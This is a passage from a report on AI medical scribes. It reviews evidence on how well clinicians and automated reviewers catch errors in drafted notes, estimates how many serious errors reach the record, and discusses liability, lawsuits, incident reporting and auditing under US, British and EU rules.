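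The main experiment with planted errors does not show this difference. In that 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, physicians reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients caught omissions about as often as factual errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). The result may not apply to consultation notes, because a doctor signing a note usually has no text to compare it with, whereas a doctor answering a written message can reread it and see what the reply ignores.

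AI reviewers are worse at detecting omissions than additions or alterations. Fox and colleagues gave language models 500 pairs of notes, each made up of a sound note and a copy with one planted error, along with the transcripts. Across eight reviewer setups, the model scored the flawed copy lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Guessing would score 50%. A hospital that relied on such a reviewer to back up its doctors would get little help catching symptoms left out of notes.

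### What clinicians change, and what the edits reveal

Clinicians change the clinical content of AI drafts as well as the wording. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the drafts and final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. Of 713 edits, 40.0% changed details of tests, procedures or orders, 30.3% changed symptoms, 27.3% changed medicines and 25.9% changed diagnoses, with some edits counted in more than one group. Only 7.2% concerned tone or the degree of certainty. In one example, a clinician replaced "one pump" of an epilepsy drug with a dose of 500 mg.

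This is good evidence that some clinicians read drafts carefully. It does not show what share of errors they catch, because the study included only notes that clinicians had edited and did not measure the errors that remained. Many of the edits also added information that the software could not have known.

At Davis, physicians changed 9.0% of the words in the median note and left 14.9% of the 960 notes unedited. In a typical note, most of the software's wording therefore went into the record, which gives some support to the Royal College of Physicians' argument about selection.

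Few edits can mean that the drafts are good or that nobody is checking them. On average, individual Davis physicians changed between 1.9% and 69.3% of the words. The physician at the low end might see simple cases, tolerate clumsy prose or sign without reading. Heavy editing does not prove careful checking either, since *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) found that editing partly reflects the section of the note and the clinician's style. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* corrected serious mistakes, such as a spouse's transplant that the draft attributed to the patient. They also edited to support billing, to protect themselves legally and to make the text sound less like a transcript.

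The Davis figures illustrate the problem. Physicians had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated but left only about 15% unedited, so they must have edited many drafts they considered correct. The British survey by Blease and colleagues is just as hard to interpret, with 41% of GPs with scribes correcting nearly all their notes and 16% correcting a tenth or fewer.

A hospital could distinguish between the explanations by comparing lightly edited notes with their recordings. If a doctor makes fewer edits over time while the error rate in the drafts stays the same, the doctor is probably checking less. The Davis team recommends tracking the share of unedited notes for this reason.

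Research on AI-drafted replies to patients has similar findings. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts. In live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts, had to edit nearly all of those they used, and did not consistently save time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports an analysis of about 146,000 conversations, in which errors and unnecessary details gave physicians more editing to do. Careful review may take longer than writing the reply, which gives busy doctors a reason to review less carefully. Bitterman, who worked on an earlier study of such replies, said in Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems* that keeping a human in the loop is essential but "isn't a single solution".

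### How many serious errors would reach the record

A rough estimate needs three numbers:

*signed notes with a serious error = notes written × share of drafts with a serious error × share of those errors that review misses*

The 31 physicians in the Davis pilot produced about 3,770 notes a month. They rated 5.3% of drafts (19 of 356) as containing an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it, such as a wrong dose in the plan or a diagnosis of diabetes in a patient who did not have it. At that rate, there would be about 200 such drafts a month, or six to seven per physician.

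The share of errors that review misses is much less certain. At the favourable end, *For the record* reports that human review of notes made with speech recognition cut the proportion with a clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of about 88%. But dictated text should contain only what the doctor chose to say, and in dictation services a professional transcriptionist often corrects it before the doctor signs.

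The least favourable estimate comes from a preprint by employees of a scribe vendor, cited by Fox and colleagues. Clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. If the automated reviewer was always right, the clinicians found errors in only about a quarter of the notes that had them. It probably was not always right, and such counts depend heavily on the reviewer's instructions. When Fox and colleagues told a model to be lenient instead of strict about what counted as an error, the share of suspected errors it upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%.

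| Share caught at review | Where the figure comes from | Signed notes with a serious error, per month, all 31 physicians | Per physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | Human review of dictated notes | 24 | 0.8 |
| 75% | Illustration | 50 | 1.6 |
| 50% | Illustration | 101 | 3.2 |
| 25% | Unaided clinicians against an automated reviewer | 151 | 4.9 |

Even at the best measured rate, a typical physician in the pilot would sign about nine notes a year that contain a potentially serious error. If the physicians who rated the drafts spotted only half of the serious errors, the true figures would be twice those in the table.

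The table may overstate the danger, though. At the Davis error rate and an 88% catch rate, about 100 of the roughly 15,250 scribe notes that physicians signed in the UCLA trial would have contained a potentially serious error, yet the trial recorded one mild adverse event. Perhaps the UCLA drafts were better, or its physicians checked more carefully. The calculation also estimates errors in records, and most potentially serious errors probably cause no harm because the patient, a pharmacist or the next doctor corrects them. Some harm probably goes unnoticed too.

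### What official guidance asks of clinicians

Guidance on scribes nearly always tells clinicians to check the draft, but it is much vaguer about how to do it. In *Regulating the drafting fiction*, Atiku (2026) analysed 74 official documents from regulators, governments and health systems. Thirteen dealt directly with scribes, and the rest covered related topics such as device law, privacy and public-sector AI. Atiku read each document in full and coded its passages under 17 headings, including consent, verification and monitoring.

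Atiku calls the convention that AI-written text is provisional until a clinician approves it the "drafting fiction". Atiku compares it to other legal and administrative fictions, which are useful because they settle who is responsible. The term does not imply deception. The convention lets a hospital reassure patients that a professional checks every note, and lets a regulator hold that professional to account. But it makes the record safe only if the clinician can check it.

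The documents call for clinicians to find invented diagnoses, missing treatment steps, confused words and reversals such as "does" for "does not". An Australian information sheet requires them to confirm that the note is "true, accurate, and complete". But few of the documents on scribes set out how long a careful review should take or how a clinic should protect that time. Professional standards don't specify whether clinicians should compare the note with their memory, the transcript or the recording. Clinicians also have to learn the product's weaknesses, explain the product to patients and write the note by hand if a patient refuses. Atiku argues that guidance cannot make checking the main safeguard while treating the work as negligible.

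NHS testers in south-west England found errors in the summaries of every scribe they tried, and the suppliers' accuracy varied over time as they updated their products. A doctor who has learned which errors one version tends to make may look for the wrong ones in the next. Ontario's privacy commissioner goes further than most by requiring software that flags unreviewed content and blocks its disclosure until someone has checked it. This keeps clinicians from forgetting the review, but they may still do it poorly.

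One person did all the coding in Atiku's study, and on re-reading the sources Atiku discarded 344 of the original 714 code assignments, which suggests that the first pass was generous. The search covered only documents in English and ended on 10 May 2026, so it missed the British guidance of July. Atiku also excluded advice from bodies such as the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners, where a doctor might well look for practical instructions. The study examined documents, not what clinicians do, and some hospitals may protect review time even without national guidance on it. The conclusion that official guidance leaves the method of review largely undefined is still well supported, since Atiku links every retained code to a passage.

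### Clinicians also make mistakes in their own notes

Defenders of sign-off can reply that no note is perfect. Fox and colleagues audited 98 reference notes written for two public collections of sample consultations and found that every note had at least one material discrepancy with its transcript. Notes in the British collection averaged 10.7 discrepancies and those in the American one 7.1, most of them omissions. This strict count exaggerates the problem, since a concise note may rightly leave out much of a conversation, but it adds to the evidence that clinicians' own notes omit a lot.

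Error figures for AI and clinicians are closer in direct comparisons. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians who rated summaries of simulated primary care records found 11 errors in the AI's summaries and 12 in those by clinicians. In a vendor's comparison of notes from the same visits, reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes, according to Fox and colleagues. Some of the physicians' supposed hallucinations may have been things they knew but did not say aloud.

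This reply changes the argument for the exemption, though. The regulators rely on the clinician to correct the draft, and have not claimed that uncorrected drafts are as accurate as doctors' notes. Writing and reviewing also lead to different errors, because doctors have to think back over the consultation to write a note but can approve a draft without doing so.

### Ways to make review work better

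Software can link each sentence of a draft to the stretch of audio or transcript behind it. A doctor who doubts a recorded aspirin allergy could click on it and find that the patient's answer was inaudible. These links make false additions quicker to check, but an omitted symptom has no sentence to click on. To help with omissions, the software would have to highlight parts of the transcript that the note doesn't reflect. Both features require the product to keep the recording or transcript at least until sign-off.

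Flags for uncertainty would address a different failure, in which the scribe invents a detail instead of leaving a blank. This happened in the errors that Fox and colleagues confirmed about patients' names and sex. When one patient's name was inaudible, the scribe used the brand name of a chemotherapy drug instead. A visible "not heard" would show the doctor where to look. But doctors may stop reading flags that appear too often, or treat unflagged text as verified.

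An automated second check has been tested more directly, with mixed results. Fox and colleagues improved the AI reviewer by having it list the facts in the transcript, then look for each one in the note. The best version caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 58.9% of the omissions graded critical, while wrongly flagging 6.2% of sound notes. A GP with 28 sound notes a day would get one or two false alarms, which seems tolerable. If the check worked as well on the critical omissions that doctors overlook, it would catch more than half of them before they reached the record. But the settings that worked on the planted errors did not transfer to real scribes' notes, so each hospital would have to recalibrate the check for itself.

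Checking a sample of notes takes less work than checking every note. The Davis physicians needed a median of 38 seconds to enter their ratings of a draft, on top of the time to read it. Unlike physicians' ratings of their own drafts, the random audits against recordings that Dai and colleagues propose would also reveal what the signing doctors had missed. Fox and colleagues spent about $530 on AI models to audit 565 notes, or just under a dollar each, although auditing real consultations would also require data agreements and privacy approval.

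All of these measures depend on someone acting on the results. Atiku recommends that hospitals budget for review time when deciding to buy a scribe. If a hospital has already filled the saved minutes with extra appointments, a flag or a link only adds to what the doctor has to read.

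## Who is liable when a wrong note causes harm

The doctor signs the note, but the hospital decides how much time doctors have to check drafts, and the vendor decides how its software produces them. One argument for leaving AI scribes outside device law is that the threat of a lawsuit will make all three careful. For this to work, whoever could have prevented an error has to pay for it, and injured patients have to be able to prove their claims.

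Suppose a specialist tells a patient with rheumatoid arthritis to take 10 mg of methotrexate once a week. The AI scribe writes 10 mg once a day in its draft note, and the specialist signs it. Two months later the patient is admitted to the same hospital with a broken hip, and a ward doctor copies the daily dose from the note onto the drug chart. Methotrexate taken daily can stop the bone marrow from making enough blood cells, and the patient becomes dangerously ill.

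### What the patient would have to prove

Most claims would be for negligence. Unutzer's *Malpractice Risks Associated with AI Generated Clinical Notes* lists the usual four elements of an American malpractice claim: the doctor's duty of care to the patient, a breach of that duty, an injury that the law compensates, and a causal link between the breach and the injury. English law requires much the same.

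| Defendant | United States | England |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist who signed | A competent doctor in the specialty would not have signed the note | No responsible body of medical opinion would support signing it |
| Ward doctor | A competent doctor would have questioned the dose | The same test as for the specialist |
| Hospital | An employee was negligent, or the hospital presented an independent doctor as its own, or it chose or supervised the tool carelessly | An employee was negligent, or the hospital ran an unsafe system |
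| Vendor | Careless design, testing or warnings, or a defect if the court treats the software as a product | Careless design, testing or warnings, or a defect if the software is legally a product |

The patient must also show that each defendant's failure contributed to the overdose.

The easiest claim to make is against the specialist, who could have seen the wrong frequency in the draft. American courts have held that physicians have a duty to keep competent records, according to Unutzer, and Medicare rules require the person responsible for the patient's care to review and sign each entry, whether or not AI wrote it.

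The signing doctor would be harder to hold liable for subtler errors. According to a chapter in the *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law* (2024), the American standard of care ultimately depends on what competent physicians do. If most doctors come to skim their drafts, one who skims a draft and misses an omitted symptom might not be negligent. English courts start from a similar test, set out in *Bolam* (1957), but since *Bolitho* (1997) a judge can reject a common practice that does not withstand logical analysis.

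The ward doctor cannot simply blame the note, because daily methotrexate for arthritis is a well-known and dangerous mistake. In the English case *Prendergast v Sam & Dee* (1989), a pharmacist misread a doctor's poor handwriting and dispensed a diabetes drug instead of an antibiotic, and the patient suffered brain damage. The court held the doctor liable for 25% of the damages and the pharmacist for 75%, because the pharmacist had reason to query the prescription. A court might divide liability for the methotrexate error similarly. But if the draft had changed 10 mg a week to 15 mg a week, which is also a normal dose, the ward doctor would have had little reason to doubt it.

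The hospital usually pays for its employees' negligence. In the United States many hospital physicians are independent contractors, so the patient may have to show that the hospital presented the doctor as one of its own staff. The *Research Handbook* also describes claims against the hospital itself for carelessly selecting or supervising its doctors, and a patient might try to extend these claims to its choice of AI. In England, a trust would have trouble defending its system if it had used a scribe without first carrying out the risk assessment that NHS standards require.

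### The claim against the vendor

A documentation company can owe damages for a wrong dose even if it makes no medical device. Relias Media's *Transcription error results in medication dose that is fatal* describes an American case from before AI scribes. A doctor dictated a discharge summary with 8 units of insulin, the typed paperwork listed 80, and staff at the next facility followed it. The patient died. Her estate sued the hospital, its American transcription vendor and two Indian subcontractors. Associated Press (2012) reported a $140 million judgment against the four. The hospital called the judgment excessive and planned to appeal.

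The maker of an AI scribe can argue that it sells a draft and tells the buyer that a clinician must correct it, a defence that is harder for a typing service to use. A patient can answer that missed errors are foreseeable, since regulators warn of automation bias. A court would then have to decide how good the draft should have been. One wrong dose does not prove that a company was careless, and no American or British regulator has set an acceptable error rate for scribes.

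Product liability would let patients sue without proving carelessness, at least for some kinds of defect. But American courts have been reluctant to treat stand-alone software as a product, particularly when it only informs or advises, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*. Plaintiffs increasingly argue that AI should count as a product if its maker markets it as influencing clinical outcomes. A scribe marketed without such claims may therefore fall outside strict liability as well as device law.

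### What device status would change

Classifying an AI scribe as a medical device would help an injured patient mainly by providing evidence, because device law requires design records and incident reports that the patient's lawyer could request. Failure to meet a safety rule can also support a negligence claim, but compliance can help the company. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), a case about a fractured hip implant, the English High Court treated compliance with regulatory standards as relevant evidence that a product was safe.

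In the United States, device status can also protect the maker. Federal law bars states from imposing requirements on a device that differ from the FDA's or add to them, and a state court's award of damages can count as such a requirement. The effect depends on how the product reached the market:

- For Class III devices with full FDA approval, the Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that most state claims are barred. Patients can still sue if the maker broke the FDA's own rules and state law imposes a matching duty.
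- For devices cleared as substantially equivalent to an existing one, the court held in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that most claims can go ahead, because that review does not impose specific safety requirements on the device.
- For new kinds of lower-risk device authorised through the FDA's De Novo route, the law is less settled. Medical Economics (2025) points to *Dickson v. Dexcom* (2024), in which a Louisiana court considered whether this authorisation could block broad injury claims.
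- For software that is not a device, there is no bar, because the federal provision covers only devices.

Vendors that stay outside device law therefore give up a possible defence, but probably not a valuable one, because a scribe regulated as a device would most likely be exempt from review or go through the equivalence route. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* reports that UpDoc's diabetes software took the equivalence route. UpDoc describes the software as the first authorised device with a language model that talks to patients, and it is an exception to the Congressional Research Service's finding that no authorised device appeared to use generative AI.

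The Royal College of Physicians is only partly right to complain that the exemption moves responsibility onto clinicians and trusts. Registering a scribe as a Class I medical device would not make its vendor liable for a wrong dose, and the specialist would still have signed the note. But the vendor would have had to collect evidence that could help the specialist or the trust recover part of the damages from the vendor.

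### Contracts, insurers and professional regulators

A contract between the hospital and the vendor can reverse how a court divides liability between them. The patient did not sign it, so it does not remove the patient's right to sue either of them. But it may cap what the vendor owes the hospital, or require one side to cover the other's losses (an indemnity). According to KevinMD (2026), an opinion article on a site for doctors, most vendors assign ownership of the output to the user while disclaiming responsibility for it.

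Hospitals can bargain over these terms. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, recommend careful licence negotiation as an important way to reduce risk. Large health systems can do this more easily than small practices, and because the terms are secret, it is harder for buyers to learn what others have obtained. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* notes that indemnity clauses are confidential and for that reason offers no specific advice on them.

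Malpractice insurers mostly tell doctors that the risk is theirs. Srivastava, an insurance executive quoted by Medical Economics, said that physicians "bear the biggest risk". *Using AI medical scribes*, from the Texas insurer TMLT, lists inaccurate documentation and loss of privacy among the growing risks. McGuireWoods advises providers who use clinical AI to check what their malpractice policies cover.

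Doctors in England face less financial risk. State-backed schemes run by NHS Resolution cover negligence by trusts and, since April 2019, by NHS general practices. The cost of a scribe's error may therefore fall on the NHS unless it recovers money from the vendor. The schemes do not cover professional disciplinary proceedings, so doctors rely on bodies such as Medical Protection for help with those.

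Professional regulators also hold clinicians responsible for their records. Britain's General Medical Council requires doctors to keep clear and accurate records, with no exception for text drafted by software. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents American medical licensing boards, said in 2024 that doctors remain responsible when they use AI. Neither body regulates vendors, so these statements put pressure only on the doctor who signs the note.

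### The new European directive and reform in Britain

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, will make claims against vendors easier. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and it covers scribes that are not medical devices. A patient has to prove that the scribe was defective and caused the injury, but not that the vendor was careless.

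Several provisions bear directly on the methotrexate case:

- If the patient presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court can presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely.
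- The company remains liable for defects that its own updates introduce, and its contracts cannot limit what it owes the patient.
- The specialist's failure to spot the error does not reduce the vendor's liability to the patient, although the vendor can try to recover part of the damages from the specialist or the hospital.

The vendor could still argue that a scribe is not defective if a reasonable user would expect to check its drafts. It might also argue that a note is information, which the directive's preamble excludes. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper containing wrong health advice was not a defective product. The comparison with a scribe looks weak, because the patient would be complaining about the software that changed the dose.

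Device status still matters under the directive because a court presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury. The maker of a plain scribe outside device law has fewer such requirements to meet. Scribes already on the market stay under the old rules, although a substantial software update can bring them under the new ones.

Duffourc and Gerke (2024) look to Europe for lessons for American law in *Decoding U.S. Tort Liability in Healthcare's Black-Box AI Era*. Britain is a closer comparison. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the old European product liability directive, covers "goods", but it is unsettled whether these include software supplied over the internet. In 2025 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, began reviewing whether the Act suits digital products and AI. Until Parliament changes the Act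 or a court settles its meaning, an English patient would be safer suing the vendor for negligence.

### The lawsuits so far

*Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* (Brady, 2026) reported in September that no public malpractice case had involved an AI scribe. Bill Satterwhite, a physician and lawyer interviewed for the article, said "that doesn't mean there are zero". Parties often settle claims confidentially, and a patient may not know that software drafted the note. Malpractice cases also take years, and most American doctors who use scribes started recently. The absence of public cases is therefore weak evidence that scribes are safe.

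The best-known lawsuit about scribes concerns consent to recording. Jose Saucedo, a patient in San Diego, filed a proposed class action against Sharp HealthCare on 26 November 2025. He alleges that a Sharp clinic used Abridge to record his July appointment without his consent, and that he learned of it from the visit notes. *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (De Marco, 2025) also reports an allegation that Sharp falsely documented patients' consent.

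If that allegation is true, the dispute is partly about a wrong note. The plaintiff does not need to show a clinical injury, however, because California law generally requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation. The suit cites damages of $5,000 per violation, according to ArcaMax, and the plaintiff's lawyers estimate that Sharp recorded about 100,000 consultations. At one violation per consultation, damages would total $500 million, but no court has certified a class or found any violation. Sharp said that patient safety and privacy were its priorities and declined to comment on the litigation. *Is your ambient scribe high-risk under the EU AI Act?* (Braidwood, 2026), from a company that sells AI audit logs, said the case was still at an early stage in April.

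Patients filed a similar proposed class action against Sutter Health and MemorialCare, two other Californian providers, on 8 April 2026, TechTarget reported. They allege that the providers used Abridge without consent. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the vendor is not a defendant in one such suit, although the alleged transfer of recordings to the vendor's servers is central to the claim. So far, patients have mostly sued the organisations that treated them.

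### Whether to keep the recording

In the methotrexate case, the recording would show who made the mistake. If the specialist said "once a week", the patient can prove that the note was wrong, and the specialist can show that the software introduced the error. But the recording also proves that the specialist signed the note without correcting it. If the specialist said "once a day" by mistake, the recording clears the vendor. Either way, it confirms that the ward doctor received a wrong dose from someone else.

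Doctors and hospitals also fear that a recording could support a patient's claim against them. Hippo Education's *Medical Malpractice and AI Scribing Apps* gives the example of a patient who mentions fleeting chest pain. The clinician judges that it doesn't come from the heart and leaves it out of the note. If the patient later sues over a missed diagnosis, the recording would confirm that they mentioned the pain. A recording would also protect a clinician whose patient wrongly claimed to have reported a symptom.

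IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a patient group's summary of an article in the New England Journal of Medicine, reports that many hospitals delete transcripts as soon as they finalise the notes, mainly for fear of malpractice claims, while AI companies keep the data. The vendor could then hold the only evidence. In the Sharp case, the clinic allegedly told Saucedo that recordings stayed on the vendor's servers for about 30 days. A recording deleted after 30 days would be gone before the methotrexate patient was admitted to hospital.

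Kuhn warns that transcripts, drafts and metadata can persist outside the clinical record after the audio is deleted, and can become relevant in litigation. The law firm Epstein Becker Green says health systems must also classify prompts and confidence scores. A score showing that the software was unsure of the dose would help the patient's case, especially if the specialist never saw it. American parties generally have to preserve relevant evidence once they expect a lawsuit, so a hospital is safer deleting files under a routine policy than deleting one after a complaint.

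Patients' rights to obtain the audio before suing differ by country. In *Raphael v. Mantei*, which the American Medical Association calls one of the first such rulings in the country, a Washington court ruled against a patient's access to exam-room audio. That ruling does not necessarily settle whether a court would order disclosure in a malpractice case. In Britain, data protection law generally lets patients request a copy of a recording that identifies them, if the organisation still has it.

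### Whether liability alone will make vendors careful

The argument for relying on lawsuits is strongest for vendors with many customers. One fault in a model can affect thousands of doctors, so the vendor has more reason than any single clinic to find and fix it. A judgment like the $140 million one in the insulin case could ruin a small vendor, and large hospitals can demand indemnities. Liability also does not require a regulator to decide in advance which functions are dangerous.

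In practice, few injuries would lead to a claim. According to Unutzer, a claim requires that the software make a significant error, the doctor miss it, the note fall below the standard of care, and the error harm the patient. Unutzer considers this sequence unlikely in any one case and the overall risk of liability low. In a 1991 study of New York hospitals, Localio and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of negligent injuries led to a malpractice claim. The share may be even lower for errors in notes, since the patient may never learn that a symptom was left out.

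On the most favourable estimate of how many errors review catches, the 31 physicians in the Davis pilot would together sign about 290 notes a year with a potentially serious error. If one in 100 of those notes injured a patient and 2% of the injuries led to a claim, the group would face one claim about every 17 years. A vendor serving 10,000 similar physicians would be linked to about 930 injuries a year but only about 19 claims, most of which would probably name the doctor or hospital first. The one-in-100 figure is an assumption, but whatever the true rate, a vendor that paid for 2% of the harm would save about $20,000 by preventing $1 million of injuries.

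Liability puts the most pressure on the clinicians who sign the notes, even though they can only correct a draft and cannot change the model that produced it. *Liability Risks of Ambient Clinical Workflows With Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of cancer care, where more than 400 types of disease have their own terminology and a documentation error can change a patient's life. The vendor is best placed to test for such errors across its customers. A duty to report errors would strengthen the threat of a lawsuit against the vendor, because a patient's lawyer could use, for example, 20 earlier reports of the same dosing fault to show that the vendor knew about it and did not fix it.

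## Monitoring the tools after release: what reporting has found and what is proposed

Reports of a fault can help patients who are later injured by it. Critics of the exemption expect medical device status to produce such reports, and so reveal harm that the health service now misses. Britain offers a partial test, because from April 2025 to July 2026 NHS England expected suppliers to register summarising scribes as medical devices.

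### Registration and reports before the exemption

Few suppliers registered at first. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* identified 118 AI scribes by searching the web, NHS procurement portals, vendors' material and the MHRA's public register from 1 to 15 November 2025. Nine claimed Class I status, and six of those could be traced on the register, under the same company or a clearly linked one.

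Some of the other makers had no British rule to follow, since 15 products were closed to UK users and only 46 were clearly available in the UK or to the NHS. Even if all nine claims were for those 46 products, four in five of the 46 had none. Of the 118 products, 88 had a statement about data protection, but the researchers could rarely find documents to support one.

NHS England's supplier registry appeared after the researchers had finished. It probably had more effect than the guidance, because suppliers needed Class I status to join. By May 2026 it listed 23 suppliers.

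Registration increased, but few problems were reported. The MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, through which clinicians and patients report problems with medicines and devices, received five reports about scribes in the 12 months to early May 2026, HSJ reported on 26 May. They concerned wrong information in the output, files that failed to save, and patient consent.

HSJ then looked up the 23 registry suppliers on the Yellow Card website and found only three. Anyone with a complaint about the other 20 had to use a separate form, until HSJ asked about them and the MHRA added them all. All the suppliers had declared a Class I device to join the registry, so the MHRA had apparently not linked its records of registered devices to the website for reporting faults.

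Five reports is very few compared with what GPs tell researchers. Of the 141 scribe users whom Blease and colleagues surveyed, 20 described the errors they encountered as significant to critical. If all 141 used a scribe for half of 28 patients a day, 200 days a year, they would together produce about 395,000 notes a year. Even if only one signed note in 5,000 were seriously wrong, they would sign about 80 such notes a year.

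Hugh Harvey, founder of the consultancy Hardian Health, told HSJ that people underuse the scheme partly because they don't know about it and partly because reporting takes effort. GPs have little reason to spend ten minutes reporting a wrong dose that they corrected in ten seconds, and they can't report errors they don't notice.

This record is a poor test of registration, because for much of the period few makers were registered and the reporting website omitted most of those that were. It does count against the assumption that device status is enough for harms to be reported. The five reports provide almost no evidence on whether scribes are safe.

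### What self-declared Class I status adds

Makers of Class I devices have duties that exempt makers do not. Since June 2025 device makers in Great Britain have needed a written plan for post-market surveillance, according to RegDesk, a regulatory consultancy. They must report a serious threat to public health within 2 days, and a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in a patient's health within 10 days. The MHRA can also find Class I makers on its register and ask for their evidence.

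These duties work best for faults that users notice. If notes vanish when doctors save them, practices will complain, and the maker must then decide whether the fault could hurt someone and tell the MHRA if so. If the tool is not classed as a medical device, the maker can fix the fault without telling the MHRA, or leave it unfixed.

Reporting rules work much less well for omissions. Suppose an AI scribe leaves a woman's chest pain on the stairs out of her note, and she has a heart attack six months later. Nobody compares the note with the recording, because the practice has deleted it. Nobody complains to the maker, so even a maker that follows every rule has nothing to report. Classifying the scribe as a medical device would help her, or the next patient, only if the maker's surveillance plan included looking for omissions. For Class I devices, no outside certifier reads that plan before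 the product goes on sale, and only makers of higher-class devices have to write periodic safety update reports.

The lowest class may also grow. HSJ reports that under draft British rules a company could self-certify a chatbot for treating severe mental illness, in the same category as a walking stick. The MHRA would then have to divide its attention between summarising scribes and software that seems far more dangerous.

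### The safety investigation

HSSIB opened its investigation into hospital scribes eight days after the MHRA published the exemption. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* gives three reasons. People in national bodies and elsewhere had described possible safety problems, and hospitals were adopting scribes faster than anyone was studying the risks. There were also signs that the systems for recognising and reporting AI incidents were too immature to give confidence that they would find new risks.

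The investigators will ask how AI scribes have contributed, or may contribute, to harm, what safety risks they carry, and how people understand accountability for the tools' safety, locally and nationally. They will use a general framework for analysing AI systems, and have invited patients, families and staff to describe their experiences. They expect to report in summer 2027.

An investigation can trace one wrong note through a hospital to a patient, which the pilots and surveys did not do. It can't show how often this happens, and it will rely heavily on cases where someone already suspects the scribe. HSSIB has also limited its work to acute care for adults, so a GP's referral letter that omits a symptom is outside its main scope. HSSIB makes recommendations to the bodies that regulate products but does not regulate them itself. Rosie Benneyworth, its interim chief executive, said in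 HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026) that it will consider wider proposals for AI regulation as the work proceeds.

### What monitoring would need

Incident reports alone can't show how often scribes cause problems, because they don't include the total number of notes written with them. Five reports in a year would be alarming if doctors had written 10,000 notes with scribes, but unremarkable for 10 million, if so low a count could be believed. Vendors already have the total on their servers. Each month, a vendor could report how many notes each version of its product drafted, and in what kind of clinic, without disclosing anything about a patient.

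Auditors would also have to look for errors that nobody has noticed. They would pick signed notes at random, listen to the recordings and mark what each note omitted, added or changed, and how much it mattered. Ekstrom recommends comparing AI notes with verbatim transcripts, the same clinician's earlier notes and colleagues' notes. The comparisons with other notes help to separate the software's faults from the ordinary faults of medical records.

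The size of the audit limits what it can show. If a share *p* of notes contains a serious error, the chance that *n* randomly chosen notes are all sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. This is the rule of three, which also gave the limit on harm in the UCLA trial. So if an auditor finds no serious error in 300 notes, the true rate is probably below 1%, but the audit can't show how far below. At 1%, a GP who used the scribe for 28 patients a day on 200 days a year would still sign about 56 notes with serious errors.

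The table shows how the auditing work grows at lower rates. It assumes that a person takes 15 minutes to audit a note and that AI models cost just under a dollar a note, which is what Fox and colleagues paid.

| Rate to rule out | Notes needed, all sound | Time for human auditors | Cost of AI auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 100 | 300 | 75 hours | $280 |
| Above 1 in 500 | 1,500 | 375 hours | $1,400 |
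| Above 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 750 hours | $2,800 |
| Above 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 | 3,750 hours | $14,100 |

No GP practice could audit 15,000 notes, but a vendor with 10,000 clinicians using its tool would need fewer than two from each. This is the strongest argument for giving the duty to audit to the vendor, or to a national body that pools the results.

AI auditors take less staff time than human auditors but are less reliable. The best version that Fox and colleagues tested caught 58.9% of critical omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of sound notes. At those rates, ruling out critical omissions in more than 1 in 5,000 notes would take about 25,500 notes, compared with 15,000 for human auditors. The AI would raise about 1,600 false alarms, which people could check in about 400 hours, a ninth of the time they would need to audit 15,000 notes themselves. The test rates come from planted errors,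 so a vendor would first have to measure the catch rate on its own product.

Random samples also provide little information about small groups of patients. If 5% of consultations involve an interpreter, a sample of 3,000 notes will include about 150 from these consultations, enough to rule out only error rates above 2%. Ekstrom therefore proposes oversampling multilingual and interpreted consultations.

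Finally, auditors need to know when the software changes. Suppose a vendor replaces its language model in October and the new one drops allergies more often. An audit of the whole year would mix nine months of the old model with three of the new, which could hide the fault. With the date and version number, an auditor can compare the two periods. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in serious errors in signed notes from 1% to 2%, the auditor would need about 2,300 notes from each period. Drafts contain more errors, so about 430 from each period would be enough to detect a rise from 5% to 10%. Checking drafts measures the software's errors, but not how many remain in the signed notes that later clinicians will read.

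### Who would report what, and under what power

In September 2026 the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an expert body the MHRA set up to advise the government, made the broadest British proposals. The FDA had raised similar ideas in a discussion paper that August. The table compares these with three other proposals.

| Proposal | Who would report | What they would report, and to whom | Power behind it | Does it reach scribes outside device law? |
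|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Commission | Device makers, and clinicians through a better Yellow Card scheme | Regular performance figures, falling performance, new risks and incidents, to the MHRA | Device law, with fines | Only if Britain changes which products count as devices |
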